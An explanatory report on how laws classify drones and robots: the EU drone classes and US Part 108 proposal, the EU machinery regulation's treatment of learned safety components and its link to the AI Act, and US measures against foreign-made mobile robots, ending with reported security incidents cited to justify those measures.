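Flights in the "open" category need no prior permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. It may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. A flight that does not meet all of these conditions usually falls into the "specific" category, where the operator must assess the risks and get authorisation. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those that carry people.

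A drone's class label shows which design requirements it meets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes these requirements in the *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*.

| Class | Mass, including payload | Speed | Other main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | 19 m/s in level flight | Cannot climb above 120 m |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J transmitted to a head | 19 m/s in level flight | 120 m, or an adjustable height limit |
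| C2 | Under 4 kg | No maximum, but a slow mode of 3 m/s | 120 m, or an adjustable height limit |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | No maximum | Under 3 m across; 120 m, or an adjustable height limit |
| C4 | Under 25 kg | No maximum | Almost no automatic control |

C2 drones other than fixed-wing ones must have a slow mode, which greatly reduces their kinetic energy. A 4 kg drone carries 722 J at 19 m/s but only 18 J at 3 m/s, less than half of what a C0 drone carries at full speed. The slow mode limits this energy only while the drone is flying, because a drone that loses power speeds up as it falls, whichever mode it was in.

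For C1, the maker can choose between a mass limit and an energy limit. The energy limit applies to an impact at terminal velocity, the speed at which air resistance balances the weight of a falling object:

v² = 2mg / (ρ × c × A)

Here ρ is the density of air, A is the area the drone presents to the air, and c describes how much its shape slows it down. Putting this speed into the formula for kinetic energy gives

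E = m² × g / (ρ × c × A)

Doubling a drone's mass without changing its size or shape quadruples its impact energy after a long fall, so energy depends more strongly on mass in a fall than in level flight. A 0.9 kg drone with an illustrative drag coefficient times frontal area (c × A) of 0.03 m² has a terminal velocity of about 22 m/s and an energy of about 216 J. To keep the energy transmitted to the head below 80 J, the drone must transmit less than 37% of that.

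A maker who uses the mass limit does not have to show that the drone would transmit less than 80 J on impact. An 890 g drone with a stiff body could transmit well over 80 J and still belong to C1. A soft 1.2 kg drone is too heavy for the mass limit but could qualify through the energy limit. The energy limit therefore corrects over-inclusion by admitting heavier drones that hit softly, but it doesn't correct under-inclusion, because makers don't have to use it.

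The European limit of 80 J for class C1 is more than twice the 34 J of the American Category 3. The European figure limits the energy that reaches a head, whereas the American one describes a reference injury from a rigid object. The gap still suggests that the two regulators accept quite different degrees of harm, particularly as C1 is one of the lighter European classes and Category 3 drones are barred from crowds.

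Makers can declare for themselves that a C0 or C4 drone meets the requirements. For C1, C2 and C3, an outside body has to examine the design or approve the maker's quality system. C1, C2 and C3 drones, unlike C0 and C4 drones, also generally need *remote identification*, which broadcasts the operator's registration number and the drone's position, and *geo-awareness*, which warns the pilot when the drone may be about to enter restricted airspace.

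### Class C4 and automatic control

C4 has the same mass limit as C3 but far fewer equipment requirements. The European Commission created it for model aircraft, citing their good safety record, to spare hobbyists disproportionate technical demands.

In return for the lighter requirements, a C4 aircraft must "not be capable of automatic control modes", with two exceptions. It may have stabilisation that does not directly affect its path, and a function for a lost radio link, provided that the flight controls then move to a fixed, preset position.

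C4 is therefore a design-based class with a capability-based condition. A 20 kg aircraft can qualify for C4 if a person must steer it throughout the flight, but it has to meet the C3 requirements if it can fly between waypoints on its own. The Commission doesn't explain the condition in its recital. A likely reason is that a person who steers by hand has to watch the aircraft, which keeps it nearby and makes it hard for one person to fly several at once.

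The C4 rule against automatic control of the flight path applies even when automation would make the flight safer. If a C1, C2 or C3 drone loses its radio link, it must have a reliable way to recover the link or end the flight with less danger to others. For example, it can fly back to the pilot automatically. The same function would seem to break the rule on a C4 drone.

C4 doesn't depend on how engineers produced the software. It would allow a learned component that only keeps the wings level, but not a hand-written program that follows waypoints. Software that both stabilises and steers is harder to classify. If a learned stabiliser also nudges the aircraft away from trees, an inspector has to decide whether this is a "direct effect" on the path, and might need test flights to do so.

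European operating rules also define "autonomous operation", but only as flight in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone that chooses its whole route is therefore not autonomous as long as someone can override it. Draft guidance in EASA's *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories* also excludes from the definition cases where the pilot loses control during an emergency procedure. The drone that chooses its own route could not belong to C4, however, because the C4 provision concerns what a drone can do alone, even if the pilot can override it.

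### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, which rules out most delivery services. On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal for separate rules, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The docket received just over a million comments (FAA, 2025).

On 3 December 2026 the rule was still not final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. In January, the FAA had reopened comments on which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The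 Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

The FAA's proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) flying at up to 87 knots, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). A drone at both limits has about 600,000 J of kinetic energy, roughly 13,000 times as much as a 250 g drone at 19 m/s. No padding would make that impact survivable, so the FAA relies mainly on keeping heavy drones in working order and away from people.

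Part 108 would sort flights mainly by the population density below them, using five categories that run from remote land to the centres of large cities. The requirements would become stricter as density rises. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, a company with a permit could fly over areas up to Category 3 but would need a certificate for Categories 4 and 5. Flights over large open-air gatherings would remain prohibited.

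The expected number of people hit in a crash is roughly the number of people per square metre multiplied by the area the drone strikes. If a drone strikes 2 m² in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, it hits on average 0.02 people, or one person in every 50 crashes. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it hits one person in every 50,000 crashes. Moving the drone from the city to the farmland, with no change to its design or software, therefore reduces the expected number of people hit per crash a thousandfold.

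The scheme still takes weight into account, along with the type of work and the size of the fleet. DLA Piper lists a package delivery permit that allows up to 100 active drones of up to 55 lb each, and an agricultural permit that allows drones of up to 1,320 lb but only 10 active drones. These limits make sense because delivery drones fly where people live, while crop sprayers work over fields. Drones can also be classified by origin, as in the US import bar on foreign drones, which is discussed with the laws on humanoid and other mobile robots.

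These sorting criteria do not include automation, but Part 108 assumes a good deal of it, since a company could hardly run 100 delivery drones with a person steering each one. The drones would need systems to detect and avoid other aircraft, which is a capability requirement. Individual pilots would not need certificates, because the company would be responsible for its staff. *Part 108 Explained*, by the training company Pilot Institute, describes the rule as focusing primarily on autonomous flight and quotes the FAA on "the increasing autonomy of UAS" (unmanned aircraft systems).

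The FAA proposes to accept aircraft that manufacturers have tested against industry consensus standards, instead of requiring traditional airworthiness certificates. The performance required of a learned navigation system could therefore depend on standards that industry groups write.

In Europe, these flights generally need an authorisation in the "specific" category. The operator has to assess the population below, the airspace, and the drone's size and performance, and aim for a level of safety equivalent to that of crewed aviation. Unlike a weight class, this assessment can take account of a learned component, but it takes far more work than weighing the drone.

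### A light drone with learned navigation

Suppose a maker sells a 240 g class C0 drone that its owner steers by hand. A year later, the maker releases an update with a learned policy that chooses the drone's path from its camera images. The owner can now select a person or a building on a phone screen, and the drone flies there without manual steering.

The European rules allow software updates only if they do not affect the drone's compliance with its class. The C0 requirements cover such things as mass, speed, height, sharp edges and whether a pilot can control the drone safely, but they do not prohibit automatic flight. An update that adds automatic flight would therefore probably leave the drone in C0 if the owner can still take over safely, whereas it would disqualify a model aircraft from C4. One of the few C0 provisions on automatic flight limits "follow-me mode" to 50 metres, but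 the Commission defines that mode as following the remote pilot, so the limit would not apply to software that makes the drone follow a stranger.

The mass limit still limits impact energy after the update. At 19 m/s, the drone carries 43 J whatever path the policy chooses. This bound is looser than the one on a Class I robot arm because the speed limit covers only level flight. In a powered dive at 30 m/s, the drone would carry 108 J. A policy could also steer the drone into a cyclist's face, whereas a falling drone would hit a particular part of the body only by chance.

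A drone's mass has almost no effect on where it flies. A 240 g drone can fly into the path of a motorcycle or a landing aircraft, and the damage may come mostly from the other vehicle's speed. Drones in C0, the lightest class, need no geo-awareness or remote identification, so authorities have the least information about where they are.

The limit includes the payload, so it restricts how much the drone can carry. A 200 g drone can carry less than 50 g, which is too little for most parcels but enough for a second camera or a small flask of acid. Only the operating rules restrict what the payload contains. European rules ban carrying dangerous goods and dropping objects in the open category, while Part 107 bans carrying hazardous material and any drop that creates an undue hazard. Armed drones, for which the payload matters more than the airframe, belong with autonomous weapons.

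Most of these operating rules depend on a pilot who watches the drone and can intervene. Part 107 requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone well enough to comply with the rules. When a learned policy is flying the drone, the pilot first has to notice that it is heading somewhere it shouldn't. If that takes two seconds, a drone at 19 m/s travels 38 metres in that time.

Classes based on the mass of a single drone also don't account for how many fly together. A hundred of these drones at full speed together carry 4,300 J, about as much as one 25 kg drone at the same speed, yet each is in the lightest class. Part 107 bars a person from flying more than one drone at a time, but the proposed delivery permit would allow a company 100. If all of them ran the same learned policy, a mistake in it could affect the whole fleet on the same day.

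## The European Union's list of high-risk machinery

The European Union's general machinery law, Regulation 2023/1230, relies mainly on a list of categories rather than on limits that can be measured on a single machine, like those for robot arms and drones. Makers of most machines can declare themselves that their products meet the law's safety requirements, but Annex I names 25 categories that need stricter checks. Most of these categories describe a type of machine or device and how people work with it, while two depend on machine learning.

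The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers almost any assembly that has a drive system and a moving part and serves a specific application. That includes robots, although *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) points out that the rules do not rely on the term "robot". The regulation excludes weapons, machinery designed for the military or police, aircraft, most road vehicles, and household appliances covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. Some domestic robots may therefore be excluded.

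### Who checks the machine

All machinery must meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation. Annex I only determines who has to check.

| Position of the machine | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Not on the list | The maker |
| Part B (19 categories) | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
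| Part A (6 categories) | Always a notified body |

A *notified body* is a testing organisation that a member state has approved for this work. It can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's quality system, or inspect an individual machine. *Harmonised standards* are technical standards. Once the Commission publishes their references, a machine that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

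Part A includes vehicle lifts, cartridge-powered nail guns, and the removable drive shafts that connect tractors to other machines. Part B includes several kinds of saw, moulding machines for plastics and rubber, and refuse trucks that workers load by hand.

Only a few categories have numerical limits. One covers cold-metal presses that a worker loads or unloads by hand, if their moving parts can travel more than 6 mm and move faster than 30 mm/s. A press that travels 300 mm at 25 mm/s is therefore off the list, as is one that travels 5 mm at 200 mm/s. The regulation gives no reason for these limits, but a likely one is that a finger hardly fits into a 6 mm gap, and a worker has two seconds to pull a hand out of a 60 mm gap that closes at 30 mm/s. Another category covers devices that lift people where they could fall more than 3 metres.

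The travel and speed limits for presses are design-based thresholds, but the category also depends on whether people load or unload the press by hand. If a robot arm does all the loading and unloading, the same press is no longer on the list.

The list has no category for robots. The maker of a robot arm that lifts engines can do its own assessment, whereas a portable chainsaw is in Part B. This may be because people hold chainsaws and push wood into saws by hand, while most strong robots work behind fences. That explanation becomes weaker as more robots work without fences.

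The available standards also affect whether the maker of a Part B machine can do its own assessment. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the chairman of a standards committee asked whether makers would get an exemption if the standards for their products were late. The Commission replied that the law did not allow one. A year later, the Commission had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation, according to the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). It planned to restrict the use of standards that did not fully cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A maker could therefore need a notified body for an unchanged machine if the machine's standard does not cover its software.

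### How a category gets onto the list

The Commission can add a category, remove one, or move one between the two parts by adopting a *delegated act*. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within a set period.

A category of machinery belongs on the list if it presents a "serious inherent potential risk", which the Commission judges from the probability and severity of harm. The Commission also considers criteria such as how many people the harm could affect and what would happen if a safety component failed. Its evidence includes close calls, defects found by inspectors, and at least four years of accident data.

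Such a category normally goes into Part B. The Commission must put it in Part A if at least one of four further conditions holds:

- Harmonised standards do not cover the relevant requirements.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after protective measures.
- Makers keep misapplying the standards, and inspections have not brought major improvements.
- There is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for a new category of machinery or technology.

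The condition on uncertainty lets the Commission require outside assessment of a new technology before it has a long accident record. But the Commission cannot list a category because of uncertainty alone. It must first find that the risk is serious, and unreliable methods also make that finding harder.

The Parliament and the Council avoided this difficulty for machine learning by writing two categories, items 5 and 6 of Part A, into the law themselves. They did so because, according to recital 54 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), systems with self-evolving behaviour depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and connect to other systems, all of which might make harm much more likely and more severe. Earlier categories depended on a machine's use or protective function, whereas the recital treats a system's design as a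 source of risk in itself.

Accident data could hardly have justified these two categories. In April 2025, a representative of the European standards organisations told the Commission's expert group that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. Suppose 2,000 machines have a learned safety device and seriously injure someone once in every 5,000 machine-years, ten times the rate of comparable machines. Over four years, they would cause 1.6 serious injuries on average:

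2,000 machines × 4 years ÷ 5,000 machine-years per injury = 1.6

The chance of no injuries would still be 20% (e^−1.6 ≈ 0.20). A single injury would also be weak evidence, because even at the ordinary rate the chance of at least one would be 15%.

### The Commission's report on the list

The Commission was legally required to report on the list to the Parliament and the Council by 20 July 2026, using data that member states had to submit a year earlier. It had adopted a template for the data to make them comparable (European Commission, 2024).

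On 27 April 2026, the contractor CSIL was still working on the accident study. The European Commission said the national data were inconsistent, lacked detail and mainly covered accidents at work. It had tried to add other accidents from the European Injury Database, but the two datasets had incompatible structures. The Commission planned to present the study at the expert group's next meeting, tentatively on 22 October, three months after the deadline for the Commission's own report. It is unclear whether the report has come out since.

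*Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a summary by the construction equipment makers' association CECE, describes the study as support for possible revisions of the list. Participants at the April meeting wanted the study to separate accidents caused by poor design from those caused by misuse. Some argued that if the Commission added categories, it should also consider removing existing ones.

These data are likely to be more useful for saws and presses than for learned components. European Commission guidance matches the list's categories to the codes that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, uses for objects involved in accidents. A code for a type of machine would probably not show that a learned component had failed to detect the victim. The data largely omit injuries at home, so household robots could hurt many people without affecting the figures.

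### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Items 5 and 6 cover systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Item 5 applies to safety components sold separately, such as a camera unit that detects people. Item 6 applies to systems that a maker builds into a machine, and the notified body assesses only those systems. A maker that installs a component that has already passed assessment does not need a second outside assessment just for installing it.

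Both items depend on what a system does, but neither sets a performance level. A detector that misses one person in a million must follow the same procedures as one that misses one in a hundred.

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term clearly covers models that keep learning in use, but it is disputed whether it also covers frozen models, whose parameters stay fixed after training. This matters because frozen models make up the vast majority of AI systems in use, according to the testing company Intertek (2025).

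The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that frozen models do not count. Several recitals in the European Union's regulation support this narrow reading, since they seem to concern changes after sale. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving". Recital 12 describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. Under Recital 32, makers should assess risks from an "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its life.

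However, the exclusion in recital 55 also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model does not fit that description well, since its behaviour comes from training. The reasons in recital 54 also apply to frozen models. A frozen person-detector depends on its training data, and its rules are no easier for an engineer to read than those of a detector that keeps learning.

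The narrow reading would also leave items 5 and 6 with little to cover. A safety function that keeps changing itself would have difficulty complying with the ban on hazardous changes to a machine's settings, so few manufacturers are likely to sell one.

Intertek takes the broad reading, under which frozen models count. It argues that the regulation is about a system's adaptability, regardless of when the learning took place, and calls a frozen model's response to unfamiliar patterns a form of "evolved behaviour". This argument is weak because behaviour that evolved during training need not keep evolving. The purpose set out in recital 54 supports the broad reading better. Intertek also sells AI assurance services, so it would gain if more products needed assessment.

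Mahler takes the term to mean self-learning and warns that a robot could learn behaviour its maker did not consider in the risk assessment. This concern is strongest when the robot keeps learning after the assessment. IBF Solutions reports that industry groups have asked for both items to apply later.

The European Commission may address the question in its guide to the regulation, which it aims to finish by 20 January 2027. The guide was still a draft in April 2026, and AI was one of its main topics. It will not be binding, as the Commission leaves binding interpretations to the EU's Court of Justice.

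The narrow reading is closer to the text, but the broad reading fits its purpose better. A cautious maker would probably follow the broad reading until a court decides. An unnecessary outside assessment means paying a fee and waiting some months, but a maker that assesses its own product when it isn't allowed to might have to withdraw it from sale.

The narrow reading would also produce odd distinctions. A detector that adjusts its own parameters in a factory would need outside assessment. A detector whose maker retrained it every week on data from the same factory and sent out a new frozen version might not, although its behaviour could change just as much. A robot with frozen parameters and a memory that changes its later actions, as Gao and colleagues describe, might have "partially" self-evolving behaviour.

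### Two robot arms

Suppose two makers sell robot arms with identical bodies, and both arms stop when a person comes close. The *detector arm* follows a fixed program, and a frozen learned component stops it using camera images. A frozen learned policy controls the movements of the *policy arm*, and a conventional laser scanner stops it.

Stopping for a person is a safety function, so on the broad reading the detector falls under item 6 and needs outside assessment. On the narrow reading the detector falls outside item 6, and the maker can assess the whole arm itself because robots are not on the list.

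The result can differ if the maker buys the detector from a supplier. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they use machine learning. Even on the narrow reading, the supplier would need a notified body unless it followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The Commission asked for standards on AI-powered safety features in January 2025. Three months later, the representative of the standards organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

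The policy arm falls under neither item on either reading, because its policy serves to move the arm, not to reduce a risk, and its scanner does not use machine learning. The table shows who assesses the learned component in each case.

| Learned component | Frozen, narrow reading | Frozen, broad reading | Keeps learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector built in by the arm's maker | Maker | Notified body | Notified body |
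| Detector sold separately by a supplier | Notified body, unless standards cover all requirements | Notified body | Notified body |
| Policy behind a conventional stop | Maker | Maker | Maker |

Therefore, only the detector arm can need outside assessment because of its learned component. On the narrow reading, even that arm does not need it if its maker builds in a frozen detector.

There is good reason to treat the arms differently, because the scanner can still stop its arm if the policy chooses a dangerous movement, whereas the detector arm has no other protection if its detector misses someone. But the scanner can only prevent harm by stopping the arm. It would not help if the arm threw a pan of boiling water at someone beyond the scanner's range, or left the pan on the edge of a table, where it tipped over an hour later.

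The maker of the policy arm must still meet Annex III, which requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The dispute over frozen models also affects these extra requirements. As Mahler points out, a robot's user often decides its tasks and where it works, and both can change frequently. A maker of a general-purpose robot may therefore struggle to define them in advance.

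The policy arm's classification would change if its maker removed the scanner and relied on the policy to keep away from people. Avoiding people would then be a protective measure, and the policy would be ensuring a safety function. On the broad reading, it would need outside assessment. The classification therefore depends partly on what the maker relies on for safety, which first appears in the maker's own risk assessment.

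Learned balance software in a two-legged robot is harder to classify. The robot needs it to walk, but if it fails, the robot may fall on someone. If the maker relies on active balance to protect people from a fall, the software ensures a safety function and could come under item 6. The maker might argue that balancing is part of normal movement and that keeping people at a distance is the protective measure, but that would be difficult to defend for a robot that works beside people. A learned routine that lowers the robot gently after a fault would more clearly come under item 6, because it exists to prevent injury.

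### Software updates and substantial modification

A conformity assessment covers a machine as it goes on sale, so later changes need a separate rule. An unplanned change that makes a machine more dangerous is a "substantial modification" only if the machine then also needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

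Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment, but need not repeat tests on unaffected machines in a larger installation. Non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

Suppose a factory replaces a robot arm's fixed program with a learned policy from a software company, a change the arm's manufacturer did not foresee, and the arm can now swing into a walkway. The modification is substantial if the factory needs another scanner and has to alter the safety controller to use it, but not if an ordinary fence is enough, since a fence leaves the controller unchanged.

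The definition works less well when the new danger comes from what the arm handles. If the arm starts using knives, the risk rises, but the factory may not need either kind of protection in the definition. It could train staff or give them gloves instead, and the modification would then not be substantial. Recital 26 of the European Union's regulation is broader, because it refers to any "new significant protective measures", but a recital cannot override the definition.

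Planned updates from the manufacturer are not substantial modifications. Under recital 32, the manufacturer should include foreseen software updates in its original risk assessment. The regulation does not specify in how much detail it must foresee them. If a general plan to release better models were enough, the manufacturer could replace a robot's entire policy without a new assessment of the machines already in use. The updates in the invented market, which let light machines handle knives and hot liquids, might then not count as substantial modifications. For machines still in production, the manufacturer must account for design changes. CECE reports that work on substantial modification is under way for the Commission's guide.

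Annex III makes software changes easier to trace. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. It must also be able to keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years. National authorities can request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. Such requests may not help much with a learned component, because the European Union defines source code as something humans can understand, and trained parameters do not fit that definition.

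### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. As Mahler explains, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, if the product or component needs outside assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in the AI Act's Annex I. For products under the laws in Section A of that annex, the AI Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For those in Section B, only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly, and the product law has to supply the technical requirements.

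Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the machinery regulation. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028, reflect certain parts of the AI Act, and give a level of protection consistent with it.

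| Part of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 17 | The provider's quality management system |
| Article 19 | Keeping the logs that the system generates |
| Article 72 | Monitoring the system after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

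The same law postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so the move does not by itself further delay the requirements for machinery. But the machinery regulation applies from January 2027, so for about 18 months notified bodies may have to assess systems under items 5 and 6 before the detailed AI requirements apply. Makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until the Commission publishes references to AI standards for machinery.

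The main argument for the move is that makers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping laws. Mahler gives the example of record-keeping. The machinery regulation requires makers to enable data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year, while the AI Act requires providers to keep event logs for at least six months. Both laws also require human oversight, in different terms. Such duplication may be especially costly for small firms, and about 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized. Germany's machinery makers' association, VDMA, argued that the law already strictly regulated machine safety, including the use of AI, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*.

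EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the benefit in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as one conformity assessment instead of two. But in Mahler's account of the earlier arrangement, a learned emergency stop would already have gone through the machinery procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added, so the saving may come mostly from having one set of requirements.

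The European Union's own reasons for the new law include an argument against the move. According to recital 37, the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and complements product laws "without duplicating them". Recital 42 nevertheless gives possible overlaps as a reason for moving machinery. The AI-specific requirements also matter for physical safety. For example, a machine whose person-detector was trained on too few images of wheelchair users might fail to stop for them, even if it stops reliably for everyone else.

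The machinery regulation focuses on health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Mahler considers this gap less serious than it looks, because the AI Act can still apply directly to other software on a robot, such as a program for policing.

Industry support for the move was qualified. During the negotiations, VDMA complained that complicated new provisions were undermining the simplification, and it preferred keeping the original rules to accepting a halfway solution. EUROGIP expects the practical effect to depend on the delegated acts. If they closely follow the AI Act, manufacturers will have much the same duties in a single law, but if the Commission adapts the requirements heavily, the rules for machinery could end up weaker than those for other products, or just different.

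The dispute over frozen models could also determine which systems these new AI requirements cover. Mahler wrote in 2024 that high-risk status depends on the need for outside assessment. If it still does, a maker that builds a frozen detector into an arm could, on the narrow reading, avoid both the notified body and the new requirements. The requirements would probably not apply to the learned policy behind a conventional stop on either reading, because its maker intends it to automate a task and relies on the scanner for safety.

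## Laws aimed at humanoid and other mobile robots

Standards bodies and aviation regulators classify robot arms and drones mainly by how badly they could hurt someone they hit. American lawmakers and security agencies, by contrast, have begun to restrict mobile robots because they fear that someone abroad could spy through the robots or take control of them, and that the United States could come to depend on Chinese factories. Their definitions of these robots still rely on shape, weight and number of legs.

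Two of the measures are bills. The *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced in November 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying humanoids made by entities tied to "countries of concern" such as China, and stop contractors from using them on federal contracts. The *GUARD Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which three members of the House introduced in June 2026, would give a national security agency one year to decide whether walking robots from such companies pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency found that they did, or failed to decide in time, the Federal Communications Commission would have to put them on its Covered List. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first.

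The third measure is already in force. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the Covered List cannot get it. On 28 July 2026, in notice DA 26-786, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had determined that these robots pose an unacceptable risk, and the law then required the FCC to list them. The listing bars only new models, so owners can keep their robots and shops can keep selling models the FCC authorised earlier.

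### The three definitions

The FCC adopted the security agencies' definition of an advanced robotic device. *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reproduces the definition in full.

| | Humanoid ROBOT Act | GUARD Act | FCC listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Human form, or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette" | Moves on "2 or 4 articulated limbs" | Any mobile mechanical device over 4.4 lb, including its dock |
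| Control | Autonomous or semi-autonomous | At a distance from the operator, by itself or on command | At a distance from the operator, on command or in response to sensors |
| Abilities | Human tasks; understands spoken or written commands | Moving on the ground | Moving, navigating or avoiding obstacles on the ground |
| Electronics and software | Integrated AI | Must count as communications equipment or services | Sensor, network link of at least 200 kbps and control software |
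| Origin | Designed, tested, developed or made by an entity tied to a country of concern | Produced or provided by such an entity | Any robot that does not qualify as a US product |
| Consequence | No federal purchases or use by federal contractors | Security review and possible FCC listing | No sale of new models without an exemption |

A robot is a humanoid under the Humanoid ROBOT Act only if it meets every condition in the Act's column. The human-tasks condition excludes almost nothing, since sweeping a floor is a human task. The language condition is a capability-based threshold, and a software update could move a robot across it. Suppose a cleaning contractor in a federal building uses a Chinese robot that meets the other conditions but takes orders only from buttons in an app. If the maker adds speech recognition through an update, the contractor will be breaking the ban by continuing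 to use the robot.

A robot does not need to use AI or language, or have a head or arms, to fall under the GUARD Act. It could even be steered by a person by remote control the whole time. The bill also covers separate controllers and control software, which would include a learned policy, provided that the product counts as "communications equipment or services" under a 2019 law on network security.

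The FCC's definition lists humanoids and quadrupeds only as examples. A device must meet all four conditions: it can move or navigate on the ground, it operates at a distance from a person, it weighs more than 4.4 lb (2 kg) with any dock, and it contains the listed sensor, network link and software. The software may include "AI or machine-learning model weights" (the parameters of a learned component), but a hand-written program also qualifies. The definition excludes connected road vehicles, trains, drones, underwater craft, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. A footnote to the Covered List also limits its categories to equipment capable of certain functions named in the 2019 law.

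### Six machines

Suppose a Chinese company builds six new models in China. Each has a camera, Wi-Fi and control software, understands spoken commands, weighs more than 4.4 lb including any dock, and counts as communications equipment.

| Machine | Humanoid ROBOT Act | GUARD Act | FCC listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot with a head and arms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | No | Yes | Yes |
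| Six-legged robot | No | No | Yes |
| Two-armed robot on wheels | A court would have to decide | No | Yes |
| Robot vacuum with its dock | No | No | Yes |
| Factory arm bolted to the floor | No | No | No |

Seventeen of the eighteen results follow fairly plainly from the wording. The vacuum result is the most surprising, but K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC has confirmed in published answers to questions that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they meet the definition.

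It is unclear whether the bill covers two-armed robots on wheels, sometimes called "mermaids". *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (2026), points out that these robots have grown in popularity over the past year and that courts would have to decide whether they resemble a human silhouette. The bill's wording gives some support for covering them. Its definition lists a head, torso, arms and legs, then adds "or any configuration" with a human silhouette, which would be pointless if every listed part were required. However, a manufacturer could argue that they look like a person only from the waist up.

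Small changes to a machine can remove it from these rules or make its coverage unclear. The Humanoid ROBOT Act does not require a humanoid to move around, so a robot with a head and two arms might count even if its owner bolts it to a workbench. The FCC listing excludes "fixed, stationary, non-mobile" robots for industrial or medical use, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns that nominally fixed machines that people can reposition may need careful analysis. A factory arm on a cart that a worker pushes between stations might be one example. A robot vacuum with no network connection would fall outside the listing.

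### Spying, takeover and dependence

The security agencies justified the listing on the grounds that foreign-made robots create a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and that the robots' network connections create a cybersecurity risk. They said hostile actors could use the robots' data "to surveil Americans" or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

K&L Gates describes the three incidents their determination cites. In early 2026, a vulnerability let outsiders access the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly up to 7,000. A September 2025 exploit, reported to affect robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby, which might allow a "humanoid botnet" to spread by itself. An April 2025 report identified a possible pre-installed backdoor in four-legged robots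 that gave remote access to the cameras and full control of the machine.

These incidents are good evidence of a real danger, but weaker evidence that foreign production causes it. A company in any country can leave a security hole in its software, and only the possible backdoor suggests that a manufacturer deliberately built in access. On this evidence, a regulator could just as well require every connected robot to pass a security test, wherever it was made.

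Michael Robbins, head of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), an industry group, argued to a House subcommittee that Chinese companies must by law support state intelligence work and may not disclose that they have done so (*Testimony of Michael Robbins*, 2026). He added that no audit or firmware update can change which country's laws apply to a manufacturer. A robot also depends on its maker for updates and cloud services throughout its life, so the maker could add a backdoor after the robot passes a pre-sale test. This is a strong argument for considering who controls a robot's software, but a weaker one for considering where its motors are assembled.

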